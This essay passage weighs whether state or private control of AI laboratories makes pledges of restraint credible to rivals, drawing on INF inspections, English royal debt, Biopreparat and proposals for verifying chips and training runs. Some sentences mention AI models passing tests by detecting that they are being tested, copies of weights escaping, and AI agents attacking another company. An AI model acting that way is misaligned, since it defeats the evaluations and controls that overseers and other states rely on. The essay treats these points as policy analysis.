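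Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, where a factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it. The Soviet Union received a matching right at Magna, Utah, as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains. The Hercules Corporation had made rocket motors there for the American Pershing II missile until June 1987. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from the same history, calls the Magna plant the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously.

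The plant was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week. Hercules and the government's new On-Site Inspection Agency put a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres. The government built a single exit road for any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors could patrol the fence, watch the traffic leaving and examine cargo above the agreed size of 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. They could not enter the plant, and American escorts were always on the site. The United States also built apartments for the inspectors, and the Soviet Union paid for them.

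Washington seems to have secured the company's help mainly by working closely with it and asking for little. Agency staff planned the arrangements with the plant's managers, and every employee received training on the treaty and security. A week before the inspectors were due, the agency's head, General Roland Lajoie, praised Hercules for its "cooperation" after a difficult start, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history. Hercules had already stopped making the banned motors, the inspectors would stay outside its buildings, and a defence contractor has good reason not to quarrel with its main customer.

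If Hercules had resisted, the government would probably have had legal grounds to insist. Stockton and colleagues concluded that it can make consent to inspections a condition of a contract, provided the inspections are rationally related to that contract. Inspections under a missile treaty are plainly related to a contract for missile motors. But a developer that sells the Pentagon a translation service could reasonably argue that its contract does not oblige it to let Chinese inspectors into its main training centre.

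The United States therefore kept its promise at Magna without owning the plant. It needed to control only one product, and it could do that as the buyer because Pershing motors had no private market. AI developers also have private customers, so the government cannot end a line of work just by cancelling an order. It could still pass a law that capped training and made inspection a condition of operating a large data centre. Such a law would give a rival much of the benefit claimed in the single-address argument, at far less expense than a takeover and probably with less alarm.

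### Counting missiles and counting models

A harder objection to the INF precedent is that inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a model. Even missiles were hard to tell apart at Votkinsk. The second stage of the banned SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, the permitted SS-25's was 3.07 metres, and both missiles travelled in sealed canisters. After a serious dispute with the Soviets over its use, the Americans installed an X-ray machine that could measure the difference. They could also choose eight canisters to be opened each year.

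If the plant shipped 80 canisters a year and ten held banned missiles, inspectors relying only on those eight openings would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one. If only one canister held a banned missile, their chance would be 10%. That was acceptable because a single hidden missile would have made almost no difference to the military balance. But a single hidden copy of a decisive model might change the balance entirely, since its owner could make more copies.

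Chips, which large training runs need in bulk, are a closer parallel to missiles because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, whereas each sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors at the gate of a national project could count the chips going in, much as the Soviet team measured what came out at Magna, and roughly judge whether the project could exceed an agreed limit on training. They would have no comparable way to detect a finished model leaving.

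## The case that state control makes promises less credible

Critics of state control worry mostly about what a government means to do with a finished model, because after a takeover everybody who might have refused to misuse the model works for the state. A rival could learn very little about those intentions by counting chips.

### Lending to a king

Economic historians have studied a similar problem in royal debt. A king who could seize property found it hard to borrow, because nobody could make him repay. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes two ways a ruler can make a promise to repay credible. He can build a reputation for paying, or he can accept rules that leave no room to default. Reputation tends to fail in wartime, because a ruler who may not survive the war cares little about borrowing after it.

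In 1617 James I of England borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He refused to return it when the year ended, and the lenders waited until 1628 for repayment. In 1640 the government of Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. Both kings dismissed judges who ruled against them.

After William and Mary replaced James II in the revolution of 1688, Parliament required the Crown to get its consent before raising taxes or altering the terms of a loan, and stopped the Crown from dismissing judges at will. In 1694 the subscribers to a large government loan formed the Bank of England, a private company that managed the state's loan accounts. If the government stopped paying what it owed the Bank, it would have trouble getting the rest of its money. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in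 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. North and Weingast doubt that economic growth alone could explain such a sudden change.

If the lesson carries over, independent AI developers could make a president's pledges more credible, as Parliament and the Bank of England did for the Crown's promises to repay its loans. A president who took control of those developers would gain power, and that added power would make the president's promises less credible.

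But *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) points out that the English lenders were often safe because they belonged to the Whig party's coalition, which voted together on religion, foreign policy and finance. Most members of Parliament were landowners, who might have gained from a default because it would have let them cut the tax on land. Interest rates after 1688 rose and fell depending on which party controlled Parliament and the ministries. In France, one 1715 proposal for a limited monarchy was meant to make it easier to repudiate the royal debt. Stasavage concludes that dividing power makes promises more credible on average, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility.

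A foreign rival has no members in the legislature. France had none in the English Parliament, and the money William's government could now borrow helped defeat France. A domestic check would protect Beijing from a broken promise only if someone in Washington with the power to block the breach also wanted to block it.

Whoever checks the government must also be able to block the breach. In *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, Cox (2016) makes the constitutional argument that people who held England's promises could expect the Commons, the Lords or the Crown to stop any statute revising them. But an American president needs no statute to revoke an executive order or launch a cyberattack. In such cases, a private developer that must supply the model is a more useful check, though its independence also needs defenders. Stasavage argues similarly that the Bank of England's privileges restrained the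 government only while the Bank's supporters controlled at least one institution that could stop their repeal. Anthropic likewise depended on the courts when the Pentagon punished it, and the two courts disagreed.

### Whether democracies keep promises to other states

Alliances offer a more direct test, since they are promises to foreigners. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), summarises the usual view that democracies form longer-lasting alliances and honour them more often. On this view, leaders who must answer to voters, courts and legislatures find it harder to break their word.

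Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, dispute the inference. States choose when to sign a treaty, and they have most reason to sign when their word alone would not convince anyone. If democracies gain the most from formal commitments, they may have durable alliances because they need them rather than because they are unusually faithful.

America's allies do not always seem convinced by its promises. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Joe Biden promised to defend every inch of NATO's territory. Poland still raised its military budget by 60% and asked for American nuclear weapons on its soil, and Latvia brought back conscription, as IGCC recounts. They may have doubted Biden, or they may have wanted to be harder to invade while they waited for help, so their actions are only weak evidence that they distrusted American promises.

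Alliance research is also only partly relevant to the choice between public and private laboratories, because it compares kinds of government, and a democracy that nationalized its AI developers would still have elections and courts. The research also covers promises between allies, who usually share an enemy, while a pledge of restraint has to be believed by the enemy.

### The next government

Patell and Guest use the term *type shift* for the risk that a state's leaders will change, or change their minds. Signalling models usually give a state a fixed "type". The types here are restrained states, which would leave their rivals independent even if they could dominate them, and aggressive states, which would not. Patell and Guest suppose instead that a restrained state may become aggressive, with probability p, before its advantage arrives.

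A preventive war would leave the rival, B, worse off by c, and domination by the other state would leave it worse off by a larger amount, V. If p is the risk of domination, B will hold off only when pV is no more than c, so the highest risk it will accept is c/V. In the earlier example of the disputed prize, war left B 30 worse off than a kept pledge, and a broken pledge left it 90 worse off. B would therefore accept a risk of one third, which matches its requirement that the pledge be at least two-thirds likely to hold.

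Suppose each presidential election has a one-in-five chance of bringing in an aggressive government. B would accept a pledge that had to survive one election, with a risk of 0.20, but not one that had to survive two, with a risk of 0.36. If an aggressive government also needed the help of a private firm that would refuse half the time, the risk over two elections would fall to 0.18, and B could accept the two-election pledge. Nationalizing the firm would remove that protection, so B's safety would depend only on who governed next.

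The change could come before an election. Patell and Guest note that no official has held an advantage this large, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how that person would behave with one. A rival may well assume that the official would abuse it.

A government cannot dispel this fear just by spending money. The price of a takeover would be a sunk cost, which a state pays regardless of what it does later, and Patell and Guest's model implies that paying it would not reveal the state's intentions. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, since it means to dominate afterwards, so it would be at least as willing to pay. A penalty for breaking the pledge could change its behaviour, but the penalty would have to be larger than everything the state expected to gain from domination.

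The best reply is that democracies change course less than people think. Ashley Leeds and Michaela Mattes examined changes of leader around the world from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), they argue that a new leader with different supporters may want a new foreign policy, but that democratic elections and rules of policymaking reduce the incentive and opportunity to adopt one. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found a similar pattern in decisions to maintain alliances in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009). In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (2004), McGillivray and Smith found that trade between states fell when autocracies changed leaders but stayed fairly constant when democracies did. Mattes applied the argument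 to the United States under Obama, Trump and Biden in the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023).

But an average is only modest comfort to a state that fears for its survival. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Barack Obama had never submitted the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could leave without anyone's consent. A pledge on AI that rested on a conversation between two presidents would be just as easy to abandon.

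Private firms also change what they are willing to do. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. A rival should therefore not treat a firm's current scruples as permanent. The rival still gains from private ownership, because a new president and a new chief executive would both have to be willing to break a promise to it, and they usually take office at different times and for different reasons.

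### A project that looks like a weapon

A government might alarm its rival merely by taking charge of AI development. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines this idea on its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters think that the first state to build *artificial superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments know this. If they are right, those governments have a strong reason to attack preventively, perhaps with a limited strike on the project's data centres and chip factories. In one war game about such a race, the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

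Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the project might avoid an attack. The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, but its demand for electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

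Espionage makes the choice worse. If the rival can steal the project's work, the expensive lead disappears, but if tight security prevents theft, the rival has more reason to use force.

This is a strong argument against racing, but most of it does not depend on who owns the laboratory. If Anthropic or OpenAI were about to build a system that could disarm China, Beijing would have much the same reason to attack. Private executives can sound threatening too. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman recommend that states agree not to race, rather than leave the race to companies.

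They think such an agreement is achievable because each side would prefer mutual restraint to winning a dangerous race. In their illustration, each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it receives 2 and the other receives nothing. Let x be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10x and building is worth 2x + (1 − x), so a state should hold back whenever x is at least one ninth. This threshold is very low only because the illustration assigns so little value to winning the race. A government that expected to control its superintelligence and profit from dominance would assign quite different payoffs.

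Ownership probably still affects how a rival reads ambiguous evidence. A commercial laboratory has customers, so it has an innocent reason to buy more chips. If the Pentagon had just taken over the project, that explanation would be harder to give. If the takeover also cut off foreign customers and investors, the rival would have less to lose from attacking.

### Foreign owners

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants to give rivals more to lose. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies owned by people all over the world develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. In the version he describes in most detail, one American company, "AGI Corp", would sell shares on the stock market to individuals, pension funds and governments, including governments hostile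 to the United States. A single country might own up to 20% of the company.

The company would have three classes of shares, which in Bostrom's illustration carry one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Anyone could buy the ordinary, one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI could buy the other two classes, and the company might reserve the highest class for its founders and other key parties. Suppose the company issues a billion ordinary shares, a million of the highest class and none of the middle class. Each of these two classes then has a billion votes. If Chinese investors bought 20% of the ordinary shares, they would be entitled to almost 20% of the profits but only 10% of the votes. They could argue at shareholders' meetings but could not stop a sale to the Pentagon.

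The United States would keep its power to regulate. It could forbid an unsafe product, halt development until the company met certain standards, and vet the staff for spies. But it would give up the power to nationalize the company, tax it punitively, or force foreigners to sell.

Bostrom thinks this could calm a rival in several ways. The rival's government would share in the profits and have some say, and members of its elite who owned shares would lose money if the company's data centres were destroyed. American shareholders would also have a reason to resist if Washington tried to seize the company. By contrast, about 96% of the world's people would have no stake in a purely American state project. Bostrom does not think shares would persuade China to give up its own programme today, especially since Washington might refuse to export the most capable systems. But he thinks they might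 make China race a little less urgently.

The shares reassure B only if B expects to keep them. In the example of the disputed prize, peace without a trusted pledge was worth 20 to B and attacking was worth 70. A shareholding that B would lose by attacking would therefore have to be worth 50 to make peace as attractive as attacking. If B saw an even chance that Washington would confiscate the shares anyway, they would have to be worth 100. The risk of confiscation would also be greatest if Washington decided to coerce B, because it would then be unlikely to keep paying B dividends.

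Bostrom admits that confiscation is a serious danger. An AGI company might earn enormous profits while putting many people out of work, which would make it a tempting target for politicians, who could use national security as an excuse. The proposed defences include treaties, public promises, foreign holding companies, and data centres and copies of the weights in several countries. The most ambitious is a shared kill switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the company's American data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a requirement of four messages, for example, the data centres would shut down only if at least six countries withheld theirs.

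Patell and Guest suggest a similar arrangement, an *escrow* in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. This is the right kind of penalty, because a state that kept its promise would not suffer it. But losing the chips might seem trivial compared with the gains from domination, and a sufficiently powerful government might take them back by force. The kill switch, meanwhile, would not disable copies of the weights on other machines.

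Foreign ownership does not always protect a company from its host government. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos after 2003, even though its main owners held it through companies in places such as Cyprus. An arbitration tribunal awarded them $50 billion in 2014, and more than a decade later they were still trying to collect it. American investors and courts would resist a seizure much better than Russian ones could, but Washington has been acquiring influence over companies without seizing them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counts a dozen firms in which the Trump administration obtained shares or special rights within a year. The administration used its special rights in U.S. Steel, which the Japanese company Nippon Steel had bought, to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. R Street's objections to such stakes concern cronyism, weaker innovation and political control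 of speech, not the credibility of promises abroad. But the steel case suggests that foreign owners may keep their property and still lose an important decision to the host government.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union used its control of a whole industry to hide its violation of an arms control treaty. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. By 1974 it had created Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other civilian products but secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox.

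Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. The whole weapons programme, which also included military laboratories, employed roughly twice as many. In wartime, he wrote, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year.

The civilian work was a good disguise because much of it was real. Biopreparat officially belonged to a government department for the microbiological industry, but a general ran it and the Defence Ministry paid for its secret research. Employees learned only what their own tasks required and had cover stories for outsiders. Many of those who knew more believed the United States was secretly doing the same. The treaty provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union had no independent press, courts or shareholders to question the work.

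An accident nearly exposed the wider programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris and described the institute's work. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately. Their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but the hosts lied to them and obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered its end. Alibek left for the United States later that year.

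Nobody had disobeyed the Soviet leadership. State control helped it break a promise it had probably never intended to keep, by giving it laboratories, cover for the work and the means to silence people. A rival that looked only at how firmly Moscow controlled its biologists would have learned that Moscow *could* comply, and might have trusted it too much.

But the American government controlled its biological weapons programme just as directly, and it mostly kept its promise to give the weapons up. Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the army had destroyed its stocks by 1973. A Central Intelligence Agency official kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. This breach by an agency was tiny compared with Biopreparat, and a committee of the Senate, which was independent of the president, exposed it in 1975.

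The comparison suggests that the leaders' aims and the institutions around them mattered more than state ownership itself. Biopreparat is good evidence that state control is not enough to make a promise credible, especially without inspections. It is poor evidence that a government with full control usually breaks its word, since the case became famous for the cheating. Estimating how often state control leads to cheating would require a list of state programmes under similar treaties, including those that complied, and some allowance for undiscovered breaches. A fair test would also need private industries that faced the same temptation, and the Soviet Union had none.

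### When there is nobody left to refuse

Even the Soviet state depended on people, and one of them gave up its power. Soldiers and officials have also stopped governments by refusing to act. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building where Yeltsin was holding out. They had no legal veto, but the plotters could not take the building without them, and the coup collapsed.

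AI could replace many of these people. A government that now needs analysts to choose targets, programmers to write attack software and officers to carry out the plan might one day need only a few officials and many machines. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country as well as over foreign states. They argue that such a system would need principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that people want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

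North and Weingast attribute the success of England's new rules partly to the threat that Parliament would remove a king who broke them, as it had removed kings before. They also think the first rebellion would probably have failed if the Crown had had a standing army like those of France and Spain. A government with loyal automated forces would be like a king with such an army, and its legislature's threats would be less credible. A state AI project could therefore weaken the checks that were supposed to make the state's promises believable.

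Whistleblowers would become rarer too. Biopreparat operated for about 15 years with tens of thousands of employees before a senior scientist exposed it. If machines did most of the work and the staff were a hundredth of the size, the expected wait for someone to talk would be a hundred times as long, assuming each person was no more likely to talk. In practice, only well-placed people know enough to expose a programme, and machines might replace fewer of them. But even a much smaller reduction in staff could let a secret last longer than the advantage it protected.

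People's consciences have often failed to restrain governments. Most of Biopreparat's scientists did as the state asked, and many armies have obeyed terrible orders. An AI system trained to refuse such orders might do so more dependably than a frightened lieutenant, provided that nobody retrained it or gave it a hidden loyalty. Private ownership does not prevent the loss of people who could refuse, either. AI already writes most of the code at the leading American laboratories, and a company with fewer engineers has fewer people who could threaten to resign, as Google's engineers did in 2018. Its managers could still refuse the government, but if the state owned the laboratory, refusal would have to come from the few people inside the government whom AI had not yet replaced.

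## What rivals believe and what they can check

The probabilities in the earlier examples are estimates the rival has to make from outside. It may be wrong about who controls a laboratory, what the laboratory is training, or whether the government could stop it. Inspectors could correct some of these mistakes, but only by seeing things the other side wants to keep secret.

### How Beijing sees American laboratories

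DeepMind, a commercial laboratory in London owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao (2025) used a collection of more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate how much the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would have written about AI without AlphaGo. The estimate came from synthetic control, a method that uses a weighted mix of comparison cases. The PLA published significantly more than this estimate, and Xiao confirmed from the texts that its researchers were using DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power.

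*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study of 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, describes similar alarm. Chinese defence writers took little interest in military AI until 2015. The most cited of the 140 articles explained how AlphaGo worked and how an army might use the technique. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, warned elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up because, in the event of war, it might not have time.

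It is hard to separate the company's influence from the government's. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced a plan that many Chinese strategists saw as an effort to preserve America's military lead with AI. The White House published two papers on AI in the same year as AlphaGo's victory. Chinese writers may have linked the firm to the state partly because the state was already claiming the technology. These writers were also mostly enthusiasts for military AI, publishing in open journals, and China's leaders may see things differently.

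Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might hold almost the opposite belief and doubt that the US government could effectively control and use AGI built by an American laboratory. He gives no evidence for this, but Chinese leaders have since seen Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI's agents attack another company.

A rival can believe both that Washington benefits from its firms' strength and that it cannot restrain them, because a firm that helps its government need not obey it. A developer might willingly sell the Pentagon its best model and still go to court over an order to stop training the next one. In the earlier comparison of private and state ownership, a rival with both beliefs would use the worse figure for each promise, 0.59 for not developing and 0.80 for not using, and so would trust the government less than either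 arrangement warrants.

Mueller's doubt would be partly reassuring on its own, since Washington could hardly coerce anyone with a system it could not use. Beijing also does not seem to be panicking. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. But he wrote that in February, before the new models and the incidents of the summer.

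### How Washington sees Chinese laboratories

American politicians link Chinese companies to China's government more bluntly. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating how American firms used models from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) called these "Chinese Communist AI models".

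The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the results on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The chairmen described China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries depend on them, and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. They compared the Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it in 2012. Some of the evidence came from classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), so outsiders cannot fully judge it.

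There is public evidence for state direction too. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, points to China's 2017 national AI plan and to an October 2018 meeting at which Xi told the Politburo that AI was a source of national power. Privately owned Chinese companies also supply the armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 338 organizations involved in supplying AI-related products to the PLA. Nearly three quarters were firms that reported no state ownership, and those firms won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups of suppliers. But a firm that sells software to the army may still be free to ignore the army's wishes on other matters.

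If Washington believes that Beijing commands its laboratories, it will readily accept that Beijing could keep a promise to restrain them, but it will be much less willing to accept an excuse if the promise is broken. If a laboratory in Hangzhou trained a forbidden model with help from city officials and without Beijing's knowledge, Washington would probably conclude that Beijing had cheated.

### Two claims to verify

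Patell and Guest, drawing on work by Baker and colleagues, divide *verification*, or checking that another state is keeping its word, into two tasks. The rival, B, has to establish that the capable AI systems it knows A has are as described, and that A has no others. Suppose B is 90% confident of the first claim and, if that is true, 80% confident of the second. It is then 72% confident of both. Even if perfect inspection confirmed the first claim, this would rise only to 80%, because B would still be unsure whether A had other systems.

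B needs to know that a private developer's training run was no larger than reported and that the company was not conducting another one elsewhere. Frontier training requires so many chips that B has a fair chance of finding a second site. A security agency is harder to check because even its acknowledged systems may be secret, and it could run an extra copy of a finished model on a few chips in any guarded building.

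If an AI system might act on its own, B has to judge how it would behave. A model can pass a test because it detects that it is being tested. Even an accurate result applies only to the model that the inspectors examined, so, as Patell and Guest point out, A would also have to show that nobody had retrained it since the inspection. B would then need some assurance that no copy had escaped.

### The "dead zone"

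Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms look alike and because it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology is easier to inspect because it is confined to a small sector with visible facilities, and inspectors can examine an enrichment plant without learning much about the rest of the country. To find out what an AI model is for, an inspector might have to examine military plans, company secrets and the model itself.

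The information could also help the inspecting state attack, leaving it more tempted to do so even if the inspection convinces it that its rival is honest. In the example of the disputed prize, suppose inspections showed B where A's data centres were and how A protected them, and raised B's chance of winning a war now from 0.5 to 0.6. Attacking would then be worth 90 instead of 70, and to refrain from attacking, B would need to be 89% confident that A would keep its pledge, up from 67%. If B's chance of winning rose to 0.65, attacking would be worth 100, as much as a pledge that A was certain to keep.

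Inspection can hurt A even if B never attacks, because B can copy what it sees. In the dead zone, any inspection that would satisfy B reveals more than A will accept. Nobody has measured how large this zone is for AI, and its size depends partly on what A has promised. Inspectors need to learn far less to check a promise about the size of a training run than one about what a general intends to do with the model.

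### Ways to look without seeing everything

Some researchers are trying to build tools that would answer a narrow question and reveal nothing else. IFP, a think tank in Washington, described four approaches in 2026:

- Meters in a data centre could record its power use, from which inspectors might infer whether the chips were training a model or running one.
- Secure mechanisms in the chips could confirm particular facts about how somebody had used them.
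- Inspectors' equipment could automatically repeat a small sample of the computing jobs, to check that they matched the owner's description.
- An AI inspector that both sides trusted could examine the secret material, report only whether there had been a breach, and then erase its memory.

Sampling could work well against a large fraud. If a forbidden training run involved 300 falsely described jobs and the equipment repeated 1% of all jobs at random, it would catch at least one false job with probability 0.95. With only ten false jobs, the probability would be about 0.10. The equipment also could not sample jobs in an undeclared data centre.

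None of these tools is ready. IFP reports that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. It proposes a consortium of companies and government to build prototypes, and a contest with prizes for teams that cheat on mock agreements or catch others cheating. A suitable group of test machines might cost tens of millions of dollars, very little compared with what the leading laboratories spend. IFP also suggests that Washington and Beijing use their new dialogue to begin preparing verification measures.

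Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to accept more intrusive methods. The most detailed plan comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

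By tracking chips from the factory, each side would learn how much computing power the other had and whether any chips had gone missing. Chips already in use would be harder to find, so governments would also rely on compulsory reports, electricity records, spies and inspections of suspicious sites. At monitored sites, inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to see what the chips were doing. Interviews with researchers could reveal work on better training methods, which might not show up in a count of chips.

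The limit of 16 chips is strict because the limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but a thousand hidden chips would take only a month. If the limit were 10²⁶ instead, those thousand chips would need about eight years. Governments that set a lower limit therefore have to search for much smaller sites.

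Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that governments lack the will. IFP agrees that a reliable agreement now would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or even closing data centres. So states could probably check a limit on training soon if they let inspectors into their most sensitive sites, but if they insisted on tools that protect their secrets, they would have to wait for technology that researchers have barely begun to build.

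Either way, B would have to look for undeclared data centres. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of this work with satellite images, heat sensors, chip sales records and human sources. B can gather such evidence without A's consent, but it might be reluctant to show other states how it had discovered a breach.

### What counting chips misses

A limit on computing operations weakens as developers learn to do more with each one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power used to train them had usually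 been too high. A rival that trusted those estimates might therefore have wrongly dismissed a run as too small to produce a leading model.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer who obeyed a limit of 10²⁴ could match a present-day run of 10²⁶ in a little over two and a half years. It would probably take longer, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A strict limit would presumably slow the improvement, though nobody knows by how much.

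Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as training. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep track of. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. But a researcher can leave with a good idea undetected, and if AI systems take over more of the research, there will be fewer researchers for inspectors to interview.

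### Insiders as witnesses

Employees can report things that satellites and power meters would not detect, such as the purpose of a project or an instruction to lie about it. Many might be willing to do so. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP notes that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims that the companies were close to automating AI research and that this would be dangerous.

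The letter suggests that a government that promised to restrain AI development would have supporters inside the laboratories, but it is weaker evidence that they would speak out if the government broke the promise. Signing a letter with 1,300 colleagues is fairly safe, particularly when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly expressed sympathy for the idea. Someone who exposed a secret project could lose their career, or go to prison if the project was classified.

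Even a small willingness to report a forbidden run would matter if many people knew about it. If 200 people knew and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one would report it is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A manager planning to cheat would choose those 20 carefully, so the real chance might be lower.

The law gives these witnesses some protection. California's SB-53 covers employees of frontier developers who reasonably believe their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security flaws, illegal conduct or dangers to the public and national security.

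These protections are poorly suited to a pledge made to another country. Unless Congress had written the limit into law, a training run that broke the pledge might be neither illegal nor catastrophic. The protections are also meant for people who report to their managers or to American officials, and an employee who told Beijing about a secret government project could expect prosecution. A treaty could close part of this gap by protecting anyone who reported a breach to a joint inspection body. Even then, Washington would probably hear from fewer witnesses than Beijing, because Chinese employees could not count on a free press or independent courts.

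Officials could also act as witnesses. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to place staff inside the leading companies. They would help Washington learn whether its firms were keeping a pledge, which it must know before it can assure anyone else. But Beijing would give their word less weight because they would work for the government that made the pledge.

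### Chips held abroad

Verification will remain imperfect for some time, so it would help if A had less to gain from breaking its word. The damage to A's reputation is unlikely to be enough to deter it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, or that other states could punish a country that dominated them.

The proposed escrow would put something more tangible at risk. A would keep chips abroad, where the host country could destroy them if A attacked B. Chips suit this purpose better than money because A can use them remotely and so can leave them abroad indefinitely. If A instead deposited money and expected it back on a certain date, it could wait until then and attack. Today's chips will become outdated, so A would have to keep sending new ones, and B would have some warning if A stopped.

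The arrangement works only if the chips are worth at least as much to A as what it would gain by breaking the pledge. In the example of the disputed prize, A would receive 100 by keeping its word and 190 by breaking it, so the chips would have to be worth at least 90. If they are, B does not need to know whether A's leaders are honest, because even an aggressive government would gain nothing by breaking the pledge. The penalty would also apply to A's next president.

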